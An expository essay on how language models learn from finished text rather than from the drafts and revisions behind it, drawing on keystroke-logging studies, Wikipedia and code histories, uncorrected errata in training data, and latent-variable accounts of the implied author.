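# How language models predict text that people drafted, revised and edited

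## How people write documents and how a language model generates text

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and it can then generate new text one small piece at a time, from first to last. People seldom write that way. They plan, draft, cut, return to the opening once they know the ending, and hand the result to an editor or co-author who changes it again. A model learns mostly from the finished text. The text's production history, meaning the sequence of plans, drafts, deletions and edits behind it, tends to stay on the writers' computers or in their heads.

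The revisions to one arXiv abstract show the difference. In *HateBR*, Vargas, Carvalho and colleagues (2021) labelled Brazilian Instagram comments for offensive language, and they wanted to tell readers that their labelling method would work elsewhere. *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text* (Du, Raheja and colleagues, 2022) prints three successive versions of the passage. In version 2, the method is independent of language and domain, "nevertheless, it was currently applied for Brazilian Portuguese". Version 3 puts the qualification in brackets, as "although it has been applied for Brazilian Portuguese". Version 4 removes the brackets and describes the method as "currently customized" for that language, which concedes more. A copy of the abstract collected at that point contains only the version 4 wording. The researchers dropped the claim about other languages from a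 later abstract, so copies collected after that change don't contain the passage at all.

Builders of training sets usually take documents at this last stage. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, assembled eight terabytes of openly licensed text, including arXiv abstracts copied as they stood in the server's records. Wikipedia's *Database download* page recommends a file that holds only current revisions and unpacks to about 86 gigabytes, and it warns about the full histories, which run to several terabytes. *Time Machine GPT* (2024) needed Wikipedia as it was in each of several years, so it used each article's latest revision as of 31 December of each year. For code, the collection in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) also includes only the latest commit, or saved state, of each project's main branch. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and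 Applications* (2025) calls that collection the industry standard.

### Predicting the next token

Before a model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model predicts the next token from the prefix, which is all the text before that token. It does this by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

Those single predictions add up to a probability for a whole text through the chain rule:

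p(x) = p(x1) p(x2 | x1) p(x3 | x1, x2) … p(xn | x1, …, xn−1)

Suppose a model treats each word in "The results were mixed" as one token. With made-up numbers, it might give "The" a probability of 0.1 as the first word, "results" 0.02 after "The", "were" 0.3 after "The results", and "mixed" 0.05 after "The results were". The product is 0.00003, so the model would start about three texts in 100,000 with these four words.

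The chain rule is an identity that holds for any distribution over sequences. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that a sufficiently powerful next-token predictor could therefore match any distribution of texts, including texts that people planned extensively. The rule also works from the last word to the first. Whoever wrote "The results were mixed" may have chosen "mixed" first, but the probability of the sentence is the same in either direction. So writing a text in a different order from the one in which a model predicts it does not by itself prevent the model from producing that text.

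Predicting text from left to right makes some predictions harder than they look. The correct probability of the first word, p(x1), is the sum of the probabilities of all texts that begin with x1. To get it exactly right, a model must in effect take account of everything that might follow that word.

Training uses teacher forcing, which means the model predicts each token from the true preceding tokens, never from its own guesses. Suppose a document begins "The results", but after "The" the model gives most of its probability to "weather". The model still receives "The results" for its next prediction. An algorithm then adjusts the network to raise the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the true tokens, which also raises their product.

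During generation, no existing text supplies the next token, so a program samples one at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the prefix and repeats the step. Developers can increase the chance of drawing the more likely tokens, or have the program always take the most likely one. Either way, the prefix comes to include the model's own output, along with any mistakes in it. Bachmann and Nagarajan complain that people often conflate training and generation when they argue about next-token prediction, although a model can fail in one for reasons unrelated to the other.

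A model with only this training is a base model. It continues documents, so it may well continue a list of questions with more questions. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data and intermediate versions for a whole family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Their base models train first on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on another 100 billion chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, and then on a batch that includes many long documents.

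Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Olmo 3 learns first by imitating example answers, then from pairs of a better and a worse answer, and finally from rewards for its own answers, many of which a program can check.

One of the resulting variants, Olmo 3 Think, writes a reasoning trace before it answers. In this working text, the model can try a step, reject it and try another. Olmo 3 Instruct goes straight to the answer. On the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think scores 78.1 percent. The same group's earlier OLMo 2 Instruct, an assistant of equal size that doesn't write a separate trace, scores 0.9 percent. The two models also differ in their training data, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the traces.

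### Planning, translating, reviewing

In 1981, Linda Flower and John Hayes published the best-known account of how people write, the cognitive process theory of writing. They distinguished three processes: planning, in which a writer sets goals and finds and arranges material; translating, in which the writer puts ideas into language; and reviewing, in which the writer reads over the text and changes it. Flower and Hayes held that any of these processes can interrupt any other at any time, whereas earlier accounts had treated them as stages. For example, a writer halfway through a sentence may notice that the previous one is wrong, fix it, see that the fix undermines the next section, and go back to planning before finishing the sentence.

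Recent work still draws on the theory. *the process of writing* (2026), a rereading of Flower and Hayes's paper, finds its observations still apt, and *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) cites the paper in describing revision as central to writing. But the theory's evidence was limited, because Flower and Hayes relied on writers who thought aloud as they worked, and people can report very little about how they form a sentence.

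Hayes later rebuilt the model. The original diagram had a "monitor" that looked like a master control over the other processes. In *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, Hayes (2012) explains that it was only meant to show that some writers plan everything first and others plan as they go, and he removed it. He also stopped treating planning and reviewing as separate processes, because both involve the same work as other writing. To revise a passage, a writer detects a problem, works out a solution, finds words for it and replaces the old ones. A written plan is also a text, produced to help write another. On this view, a production history consists largely of writing, most of which nobody publishes.

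The text produced so far remained important from the first model of writing to the last. Existing words shape the next ones for both a writer and a language model, but the writer can also change the existing words.

Keystroke logs record some of this activity. Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Writing as a Self-Organized Critical Process*, analysed logs of 4,992 argumentative essays. The logs give the time and place of every insertion and deletion, and Mikhaylovskiy could replay 4,781 of the essays exactly. Even logs this detailed do not show which mental process is at work. Mikhaylovskiy notes that a pause may mean planning or rereading, and that a writer may review a paragraph and leave it unchanged. Hayes also reports from think-aloud studies that writers often come up with more language than they write down. Writers therefore do some of their revising before they type, and even a training set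 that contained every draft would miss it.

### What a model cannot undo

Ordinary language models cannot take back a word they have generated. People sometimes conclude from this that the models cannot plan or revise, but that does not follow.

In single-pass generation, each token joins the prefix as soon as the model emits it, and the model cannot change the prefix. Diab (2026) observes in *Reviser* that the model can respond to a mistake only by adding more text after it. This limit comes from the generation procedure, which developers can change. Diab's model can move a cursor back to insert or delete text. Bachmann and Nagarajan mention a simpler remedy for ordinary models, in which a separate program checks the output for errors and, when it finds one, backs up and has the model take a different step.

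A model that outputs text in one direction can still work things out in advance. Before it outputs a token, it processes the prefix through all its layers, and that computation can concern text that will come much later. Bachmann and Nagarajan illustrate this with a small puzzle. The prefix describes a star-shaped map, with several arms running out from a centre. It lists all the links and names the centre and the point at the tip of one arm. The model must then give the route from the centre to that tip. Every arm looks alike from the centre, but there is only one way back from the tip, so a model using only the prefix could trace the route backward internally, reverse it, and then begin to write.

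In their experiments the models did not learn to do it. Both a Transformer, the standard design for language models, and Mamba, an alternative design, failed on new maps of the same kind they had trained on. Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute the failure to teacher forcing. Because the prefix contains the true route so far, a model can find nearly every later step by looking up a single link, and once it has learned that shortcut, the later steps no longer push it toward tracing the route backward. Only the choice of arm requires tracing backward, and one token per puzzle was too little to learn it from. When they had the models predict several tokens at once, without being given the true ones, the models solved the puzzle in some settings. The result shows that a model can fail to learn in training what it could in principle do, even on an easy task. The puzzle is artificial, however, and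 it does not settle how far ahead a large model computes when it writes prose.

A model can also revise a document by writing all of it again. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), three OpenAI models each write a research paper of about eight pages from a title and an abstract, then rewrite the entire paper in response to a review. The experiment tested whether the phrase "rather than" becomes more frequent when a model revises. The rewrite is a revision, but the model still generates it in a single pass, from first token to last, drawing on the first version and the review. Someone who receives only the second version sees a finished text with no record of the revision. Reasoning traces allow much the same thing on a smaller scale. The model cannot erase a rejected attempt from the trace, but it can leave that attempt out of the answer.

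So models have ways to plan and revise, but how well they use them depends on training, and the training data contains little writing in progress. Kandpal and colleagues do include GitHub comments as people first posted them, because their source has no record of later edits. Ettinger and colleagues put some reasoning traces into the 100-billion-token stage of their base models' training. But a first post without its correction is still a single version, and a reasoning trace records problem-solving, which differs from drafting an essay. The rest of the data mostly shows the results of writing, such as abstracts in their latest wording, encyclopedia articles as of the download date, and code as of the last commit.

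## What revision removes from training text and what traces it leaves

Keystroke logs show how much of a writer's work is missing from the finished text. In one Swedish experiment, a university student wrote about cheating in schools for 29 minutes. Her finished text had 377 words, or 2,289 characters, but the logger recorded 3,504 key presses and mouse movements. Some of the 1,215 extra events were arrow-key presses and mouse movements, and others came from text she typed and then removed. After her first sentence she paused for about nine seconds, typed the Swedish for "Cheating has probably occurred", deleted it with 26 presses of the backspace key and wrote "As a rule" instead. In the finished text, which is what a model would train on, "As a rule" directly follows the first sentence.

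In *The KLiCKe Corpus*, Tian, Crossley and Van Waes (2025) published the 4,992 keystroke logs that Mikhaylovskiy later analysed. They recruited adults in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each writer had 30 minutes to argue a position on one of four questions from old college entrance tests. The median writer pressed about 3,020 keys. All the essays date from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so no one could have copied an answer from it.

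For 400 of these essays, Tian and colleagues compared the logs with the scores that trained raters gave the finished text. Writers of higher-scoring essays deleted a smaller share of what they typed and inserted more, but these effects were small. Typing speed and vocabulary made up 75 percent of what the statistical model explained, and its five keystroke measures together made up only 13 percent. Tian and colleagues suggest that many deletions fix spelling or grammar at the cursor, while an insertion usually means going back to change the content. If so, much of what disappears from a text is typing errors, which are of little use for training a model. The inserted words stay in the finished essay, but a reader can't tell that they were added later.

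### Five papers logged over four months

Writers have little time to revise a 30-minute essay. *SCHOLAWRITE* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2025) followed research papers from first draft to final manuscript. Ten graduate students in computer science installed a browser extension that logged their work in Overleaf, an online editor for scientific documents. Over four months, it recorded 61,504 writing actions on five papers. The students and their co-authors then posted all five on arXiv.

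In total, the students added about 119,000 words and deleted about 62,700, or 53 for every 100 added. The ratio ranged from 30 per 100 in one paper to 68 in another. These totals are rough because cutting a passage and pasting it elsewhere may add to both counts, and because most co-authors did not take part. For four of the papers, the extension logged only one of three or four authors.

Two members of the team then labelled each action with one of 15 intentions, such as generating ideas, producing text or improving clarity. The writers spent 8 percent of their time on planning, 54 percent on putting the plan into text, figures and references, and 38 percent on revision. The true shares of planning and revision are probably higher, because the extension could not record planning done on paper or in conversation, and when a writer reworked a sentence before finishing it, the annotators counted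 that as producing text.

The writers switched activities often, producing text for an average of 2.2 minutes at a stretch. They then most often improved the clarity of something already written, and after that they most often went back to producing text. In 57 percent of working sessions, writers pursued at least three intentions. They also kept drafting as the deadline approached. Le and colleagues counted 221 stretches of text production in the first third of the projects and 227 in the last third, while stretches of work on clarity rose from 43 to 99. So writers were still adding new sentences among ones they had already revised.

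Le and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to write this way from the logs. They fine-tuned (further trained) Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on examples that gave the text before a writing action and the writer's intention. The model had to produce the text after the action. On actions it had not seen, the similarity between its output and the writer's rose from 0.64 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. This score is less impressive than it sounds, because a single action changes so little that a model could score well by copying the text almost unchanged.

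In a second, harder test, each model started from the abstract of a published paper, chose an intention, revised the text accordingly and repeated this 100 times. The test used four abstracts. The fine-tuned model used about 10 of the 15 intentions on average, compared with 7 for the original model, and its vocabulary was more varied. But three human raters, who did not know which model was which, all judged the original model's final text more grammatical and more logical. They also found its way of working more human. By their count, the original model carried out its chosen intention in 38 of 100 steps, and the fine-tuned model in 16. In one step, the fine-tuned model was supposed to generate ideas but deleted the whole abstract.

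Le and colleagues think the format of the examples may be to blame, since it presents each action in isolation, whereas a human writer's edits build on one another. The model also made only one pass through logs from five papers. We can therefore infer little from the result about what a large model could learn from a large collection of such logs. It does show that a model can learn the patterns of revision without learning their purpose.

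### Measuring how far writers depart from front to back

Writing researchers track two positions to see the order in which a text was written, which counts of added and deleted words do not show. The leading edge is the end of the text written so far, and the point of utterance is where the writer is currently typing or deleting. The two coincide as long as the writer types straight ahead, and they always coincide when a model generates text in a single pass.

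Researchers can measure non-linearity by counting the changes a writer makes behind the leading edge, which is the end of the text so far. They can also check which sentences in the finished text the writer produced out of order or moved. Both methods work well for short texts. But a novelist may type all the chapter headings first and then write beneath them, or keep rejected passages at the bottom of the file. New text then seldom appears at the end of the document, so the leading edge no longer shows where the writer is composing. Some researchers redefine it as any place where a writer adds new ideas, but then someone has to find those places by hand.

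A newer method ignores the leading edge and counts jumps. A jump is any movement of the cursor except the single step forward that comes with typing a character or the single step back that comes with deleting one. Researchers then calculate a detour for each session:

detour = total length of all jumps ÷ number of characters typed

Suppose a writer types "Mrs Dalloway said she would buy the roses herself." They then go back, replace "roses" with "flowers" and return to the end. Each of the two jumps covers 9 characters, and the writer types 57 characters in total. The detour is the distance jumped divided by the number of characters typed, which here is 18/57, or about 0.32. Someone who types the final sentence straight through has a detour of 0, as does an ordinary language model.

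The Flemish novelist Gie Bogaert logged his work on his tenth novel, *Roosevelt*, from the summer of 2013 to the end of 2015. The logs cover 386 sessions and 276 hours, for a book of 34,105 words. They contain roughly 34,000 jumps from one place in the text to another, or about one for each published word. Most jumps were short. In the median session, the average jump covered about 0.4 percent of the text, or 400 characters in a document of 100,000.

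Researchers sorted 373 of the sessions into groups with similar patterns. Bogaert mostly typed ahead in long bursts in only 33 of them. In another 20, he moved across large parts of the book and changed little, perhaps because he was rereading it for coherence. None of those 20 were among the first 100 sessions, and most came after the 250th. The researchers had no other novelist's logs for comparison, so they could not say whether Bogaert jumps around the text unusually often. The logs also leave out his early planning, because he worked out the characters and chapter structure in a paper notebook before he began typing.

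### What public histories leave out

Few writers log their keystrokes, but some publish successive versions of their work. Wikipedia keeps every version editors save. *Teams Without Teams* (Baillie-Dawe, Bothorel and Jullien, 2026) covers the histories of 52,437 medical articles in English. These contain 11,465,869 revisions, an average of 219 per article, or 199 without edits by automated programs. Other subjects may have different averages, and individual articles vary widely. The most-edited English article, a list of professional wrestling personnel, has more than 59,000 revisions, according to *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026). Editors made 2,857 changes to the article on the London bombings of 7 July 2005 within 24 hours.

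A saved revision is itself a small finished text. If an editor writes a paragraph, deletes it and writes another before saving, the revision history contains only the second one.

Scientific papers have much less public revision history. *CASIMIR* (2024) compares successive versions of papers on OpenReview, a site where authors submit work for peer review and later upload revised versions. The median paper has 74 edits between its public versions, and the average is 142. About 42 percent of these edits concern content, and the rest concern grammar, formatting and wording. Le and colleagues logged at least 5,059 actions for each of their five papers. One edit between versions can take many keystrokes, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but authors clearly do most of the work before the first public version.

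Programmers record their changes to code as they go, but the intermediate versions are often missing from a project's main history. Someone who adds a feature usually works on a branch, a separate line of development, and saves several commits there. The first may be a rough attempt, and later ones may fix a failing test or make a change that a reviewer requested. The programmer proposes merging the branch into the main code by opening a pull request. Many projects accept pull requests by squash-and-merge, which combines the branch's commits into one that contains only the net change. If the programmer wrote a function in the first commit and deleted it in the third, the main branch's history never contains that function. The original commits may remain visible on the pull request's web page, but someone who downloads only the main branch doesn't get them.

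In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) call squash-and-merge the most widely adopted convention in well-maintained projects. They took realistic sequences of programming tasks from the histories of open-source projects to test AI systems. Some squashed commits were so large that an AI agent had to split them by feature, which recovers the parts of the final change but not the false starts. Builders of the standard code collections keep only the latest commit, so they discard even this condensed history.

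### Which traces survive

Some of the production history remains public, and part of it reaches training sets. The table lists the main kinds, with many examples from the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text that Kandpal and colleagues assembled.

| Trace | What it preserves | In common training sets? |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia talk pages | Editors' arguments about what an article should contain | The Common Pile includes their latest versions, but Wikipedia's recommended download leaves them out |
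| Edit histories | Every saved version of a page | Rarely, as most builders keep only the latest version |
| Commit messages | A short description of each change to the code | Not in snapshots of the latest code, though some developers also train on commits |
| Errata and similar notices | Corrections made after publication | Often missing, even where the uncorrected text is present |
| "EDIT" notes | An author's correction inside a post | Yes, if the builder copied the post after the correction |
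| Transcripts of speech | Some false starts and self-corrections | The Common Pile includes online videos and debates in the British Parliament |
| Forum replies | Other people's corrections of a post | The Common Pile includes Stack Exchange and GitHub discussions, and general web crawls also pick up forum pages |

Most of these gaps are a matter of choice. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, publishes the site's complete revision history along with its discussion pages, and *Countering underproduction of peer produced goods* (2025) draws on all of it from 2001 to July 2021. Builders of training sets could also use the full history, though they would have to process a great deal of repeated text.

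The traces that remain may themselves be edited or incomplete. For example, the official record of the British Parliament leaves out repetitions and corrects obvious slips. A wiki talk page shows why editors disagreed over a sentence, but it may not quote the versions they rejected.

Where a correction appears also affects whether it is collected along with the mistake. A forum reply that points out a mistake is usually on the same page, so a program that copies the page gets both. This gives a model an example of someone correcting an earlier statement, which can affect whether it learns to retract its own. An erratum usually has its own page or database entry, and the original text stays unchanged, so whoever collects the original has to look for the correction separately.

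### Official corrections that training sets lack

Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, measured how often builders of training sets miss official corrections. The European Union corrects its laws through corrigenda, notices that give the right wording and leave the original publication unchanged. Gracia looked for the affected passages in EurlexResources, a collection of EU legal acts for training language models, and could distinguish the wrong wording from the right wording for 2,082 corrections. The collection still had the wrong wording for 1,989 of these (95.5 percent). Gracia also checked 337,204 of its documents and found no corrigenda.

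Many of the errors matter. Of 100 randomly sampled corrections, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Without scope, the most debatable of these categories, the number falls to 20. In one case, the French version of a directive on working time required companies to keep records for at least one year instead of two.

Gracia found similar errors in other collections:

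- **Copies of EU law on the web.** At least 124 of 1,764 corrected errors appear in their wrong form in the French and Italian parts of FineWeb-2, a large collection of web pages.
- **Internet standards.** At least 60 of 2,321 verified errata have the same problem in a sample of FineWeb, the corresponding English collection. One page, for instance, has "larger" where the standard should say "smaller". The sample is only about 1/150 of FineWeb, so the full collection probably contains more.
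- **Retracted science.** About 12,200 papers that journals had withdrawn are in peS2o, a collection of scientific papers. For 79 percent of them, nothing in the collection mentions the withdrawal.

When a writer fixes a mistake before publication, the training set includes only the corrected version. When a mistake is corrected after publication in a separate notice, the original text stays unchanged, and the training set may include it without the correction. In both cases, the model is not trained on the two versions together.

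Gracia wrote 59 questions about serious corrections to the passages and put them to five models with between 7 and 235 billion parameters, without giving them documents to consult. Of the 295 answers, 167 gave neither the original nor the corrected version. Another 127 gave one version, which was the wrong one in 57 cases (45 percent). Only one answer indicated that the model did not know. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

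A rate of 45 percent is close to chance, so Gracia also showed the models both passages and asked which one applied. They chose the corrected passage 53 percent of the time. The four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. When Gracia added each passage's date and labeled one the original and the other a corrigendum, those four chose correctly 99 to 100 percent of the time. The models could use information about which version was in force, but they had not learned it in training.

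These results do not prove that the wrong answers came from the collections that Gracia examined. Gracia also compared a model trained on legal text that included EurlexResources with the general model it was built from. If the legal model had learned the errors from that collection, it should have given the wrong passages higher probability more often than the general model did. It did so in 53.0 percent of pairs, and the general model in 54.6 percent. A model could also have learned the uncorrected wording from official websites and other places where it is still available. Claude, an AI model, did almost all the reading and classifying for the study, and a law student checked only a few examples.

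The finding about the legal collection is better supported because it comes from comparing texts. Gracia's first search rule failed a check on 30 cases, but a stricter rule passed on 30 new ones. Gracia proposes giving each document a label that points to its correction, so that builders can replace or flag the text. Such a label worked when it was part of the question, but Gracia did not test whether it would work in training data.

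## The author implied by predicting finished text

A model trained on a finished paragraph gets the same text whether the writer typed it straight through or kept the last of three versions. How people write and revise still affects what the model learns, because it determines which finished texts exist and how common each one is.

Statisticians call a quantity like this a latent variable, which affects the data without appearing in them. Let h stand for a production history and x for a finished text. The probability of x is then a sum over all the histories that could have produced it:

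p(x) = Σₕ p(h) p(x | h)

Here p(h) is the probability that a writer goes through history h, and p(x | h) is the probability that h ends in text x. If h includes every edit up to publication, it can end in only one text, so p(x | h) is 1 for that text and 0 for any other. If h covers only the plan and the first draft, several finished texts remain possible.

The same reasoning applies to a single token:

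p(next token | prefix) = Σₕ p(h | prefix) p(next token | prefix, h)

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a history h given the prefix, p(h | prefix), is proportional to p(h) p(prefix | h). An ideal predictor, whose probabilities exactly match those of finished texts, therefore gives more weight to the histories that more often lead to the prefix. It does not have to evaluate each history separately, as long as its probabilities are the same as if it had.

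Suppose, with made-up numbers, that writers rewrite the openings of half of all essays after finishing the ending. Of the rewritten openings, 60 percent announce a conclusion, compared with 20 percent of the others. An opening that announces a conclusion therefore has a 75 percent chance of having been rewritten. Suppose also that an essay reaches its announced conclusion 95 percent of the time if the opening was rewritten and 60 percent of the time if it wasn't. An ideal predictor would then assign the announced conclusion a probability of about 86 percent, even though it has no record of any rewriting.

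### A writer who never revises

An ideal predictor considers how a text was written only to predict its final wording. A model trained on essays like the Swedish student's learns to produce wording like "As a rule" directly, without the phrase she typed first.

When a program samples from an ideal predictor token by token, the text reads like the work of an implied author who never deletes a word or returns to an earlier passage, yet whose opening already suits the ending. The opening fits because many of the people who wrote the training texts revised their openings after writing the rest.

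Planning alone would have some of this effect. *anticipation in llms* points out that people usually have a rough idea of what they want to express before they type, so a model has to anticipate where a text is going to predict its next words well. Someone revising a passage has more than a rough idea, because the text after it already exists.

Real models learn some of the implied author's behaviour far more easily than the rest. A model can write without visible deletions just by imitating the surface of finished text, but getting the opening right the first time is harder because the model has to compute internally what a human author may have needed several drafts to find.

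Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) make this argument about mathematics in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*. They treat a published solution as the outcome of hidden thoughts and add up the probabilities of all the thoughts that could have led to it. Their formula has the same form as the one above, with reasoning in place of h. They argue that the hidden thoughts matter little for routine algebra, because a textbook gives the steps in roughly the order someone would find them. Solutions to hard problems don't follow that order.

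One example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line passes through one of a finite set of points, no three of which lie on a line. It rotates around that point until it meets another, which becomes the new pivot, and this continues forever. Contestants had to show that some starting position makes every point a pivot infinitely often. The proof takes a few sentences and needs no advanced knowledge, but only a small number of contestants found one.

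The proof begins by choosing a line with about half of the points on each side. The reader learns the reason for this choice only later, and a writer who had not yet found the rest of the proof would have little reason to start there. Xiang and colleagues note that the solution is easy to find online, but hardly anyone discusses why the approaches most contestants tried do not work. A model can therefore train on the proof's opening step without the exploration that led to it.

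If this missing material matters, putting some of it back should help. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) tried this with mathematical web pages in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write out the background knowledge and reasoning behind each passage, then continued training a small, 1.1-billion-parameter model on the pages and this added text together. It scored 25.4 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 5.7 percent for a model trained on the same amount of raw text.

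Most of that gain may have little to do with recovering how the writers worked. A third model, trained on paraphrases of the pages in a step-by-step style, reached 19.4 percent. GPT-4o-mini also wrote tidy explanations, without the false starts of a real draft. But after a small amount of initial supervision, the small model wrote thoughts for its own training data and improved over at least three rounds without further help from the larger model. So a model can recover something useful that the finished text leaves out, even if an invented explanation is a poor substitute for a record of how the text was written.

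### How silent corrections change what a model learns

The effect of revision is easier to calculate for factual claims. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from any study. Suppose authors draft 10,000 claims and get 10 percent of them, or 1,000, wrong. They catch 90 percent of these errors, or 900, and miss the other 100. They silently replace 99 percent of the errors they catch, or 891, with correct claims. They leave the other 9 on the page and add a correction after each, perhaps in an "EDIT" note.

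The finished texts then contain 109 wrong claims, and a correction follows only 9 of them, about 8 percent. The authors caught 90 percent of their errors, but a model trained on the finished texts can learn only the 8 percent rate at which corrections follow errors there.

This would do no harm in an ideal predictor. It would make visible errors as rarely as finished texts do, so it would leave 100 claims in 10,000 wrong and uncorrected, as the authors did. But a weaker model might get 5 percent of claims wrong and still copy the 8 percent rate of correction.

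| Per 10,000 claims | Authors | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 1,000 | 500 |
| Errors silently replaced | 891 | 0 |
| Errors left in the text with a correction | 9 | 41 |
| Errors left uncorrected | 100 | 459 |

The model makes half as many errors as the authors but corrects a much smaller share of them, so about 4.6 percent of its claims stay wrong, compared with 1 percent of theirs. It has learned how often corrections appear in print, which is less often than authors make them.

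The 8 percent does not depend on how often the authors err. If they catch a share c of their errors and silently remove a share s of those, the share of visible errors with a correction is c(1 − s) / (1 − cs). That share would be 82 percent if they silently removed only half of the errors they caught. It would be about 50 percent if they still silently removed 99 percent of the errors they caught but caught 99 percent of all their errors, because fewer unnoticed errors would remain.

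Keystroke logs record which words a writer deleted, not which claims were false, so they don't provide real values for c and s. The calculation also assumes that the model corrects all errors at the average rate, but a real model could learn that people correct themselves more often in forum posts than in encyclopedias.

The errors that stay in finished text also differ from the ones that authors remove. In the illustration, the authors knew about all 891 errors they removed but were unaware of 100 of the 109 that stayed. The text after a surviving error is therefore mostly written as if the error were true. Suppose a local historian writes that a bridge opened in 1931, when it opened in 1913, and in the next sentence describes how the builders struggled to raise money during the Depression. If the historian had noticed the mistake, they would have removed both sentences before publication.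 Because they did not, a model can train on both and learn to follow the wrong date with a sentence that relies on it.

This can happen even if the model has learned the right date from another document. Of all the errors in the drafts, the authors eventually recognised 90 percent. Of the errors in the finished texts, they recognised 8 percent. After an error, the best prediction is therefore that the author believes it and will build on it. (An error may also suggest a careless author who will make others, but that is a separate effect.)

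Some false statements are exceptions, because authors include them on purpose. For example, a textbook may state a common misconception to refute it. But its author is correcting someone else, and usually makes that clear from the start.

Leaving more corrections in the training text would also leave in more errors, which a model can learn to make. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) compares two models on CountDown, a number puzzle. One trained on records of searches for the answer, including wrong turns and backtracking, and the other trained only on correct solutions. The first model also learned to take the wrong turns, while the second avoided many of the inefficient steps. In the illustration, putting the 891 deleted errors back into the text with their corrections would raise the visible correction rate to 90 percent, but the model would train on 1,000 errors instead of 109.

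### What a model can infer about an author

The argument about surviving errors assumes that a model can infer from a text what its author believed. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that models can do this to a limited extent. He tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia in which each article was a list of ten statements by a single author. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other.

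Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles without labeling who wrote each one, then used it to generate new ones. Of the new articles, 31 percent were consistent with the first group's beliefs and 33 percent with the second's, while 36 percent could only have come from the authors who believed everything. The network had reproduced the mix of authors almost exactly, and most of its articles did not combine the two groups' beliefs, even though the encyclopedia as a whole was contradictory. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98 percent accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through an article.

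Many authors are possible when a language model starts an article. The first statements it happens to sample narrow down who the author could be, and later statements follow from that. People, by contrast, have their beliefs before they write. They can also rewrite an opening to fit an ending that already exists, whereas a sampled opening only makes some endings more likely than others.

Andreas also describes experiments with more natural text. Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single unit in the network tracked whether a reviewer liked the product, and it predicted with 92 percent accuracy whether film reviews were positive. When the researchers fixed the unit at a high or low value, the model wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews.

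Lin and colleagues tested models on questions that people on the internet often answer wrongly. About 38 percent of the answers were truthful with an ordinary prompt, 58 percent with a prompt that attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had deliberated carefully, and below 20 percent with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. The Professor Smith prompt described how the answers were produced, and accuracy rose even though nobody had deliberated. That prompt also contained examples of truthful answers, so the description may not explain the whole increase.

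Describing an author to a model does not always improve its predictions. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and had models predict each person's responses. Adding the person's age, education, nationality and other characteristics, when available, made almost no difference to the predictions. The models may capture how people behave in general without being able to distinguish individuals.

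With ordinary text, researchers cannot check a model's guess about an author against the truth. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a method that steers one model through a random sequence of hidden states as it writes. Researchers then know the state behind every token, so they can compare a second model's internal estimate with what an ideal Bayesian would infer. The hidden states are abstract, but a similar experiment could use the number of times someone had revised each passage as the hidden state.

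The pseudonymous writer janus (2022) proposed a broader account, in which a model trained to predict text is a simulator and the characters and processes in its output are simulacra. In this account, the simulator is like the laws of physics, which govern an animal with goals but have no goals of their own. A model can therefore generate the words of an expert or a fool without holding the beliefs of either.

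The comparison with physical laws fits less well when people have revised the text. Physical laws carry a system from one moment to the next, but a language model goes from one token of the finished text to the next, and the author may have typed the later token months before the earlier one. If the model simulates anything step by step, it simulates the text as a reader encounters it, not the author writing it. janus acknowledged that the words in a training document leave most of the process that produced them undetermined. For hard problems, janus concluded that it is better to have a model simulate someone working toward an answer than to have it write the article reporting that answer, because an article's order of presentation is probably a poor order for finding a solution.

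### Predicting at once what took an hour to write

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) rejected both "imitator" and "simulator" as descriptions of language models. He pointed out that people work for hours or days on much of the internet's text. Someone may take an hour to write a rap battle, but a model is trained to predict it with a single pass through its layers for each token. Some text is even harder to predict, such as a list that gives a product before its prime factors. Yudkowsky concluded that models are trained on a harder task than being human, and that it would be surprising if they ended up thinking as humans do.

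He also distinguished between predicting a particular text and producing a plausible one. Anyone can make up a string of nonsense words, but predicting which ones a person will make up would take extraordinary knowledge of that person. The implied author only has to produce a plausible rap, not match an existing one word for word. The example still describes its situation well in one respect, because it has to write the rap without trying out rhymes and discarding them.

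Experiments confirm that people are bad at predicting the next token. *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* compared people with models on web text, measuring how often their first guess was right and, in a separate experiment, how much probability they gave to the true token. On both measures, people did worse than even fairly small models, including one with 125 million parameters, which a forum post about the study likens to OpenAI's first GPT model in size and quality. Yet people write far better than that model does, so predicting text and writing it are evidently different skills.

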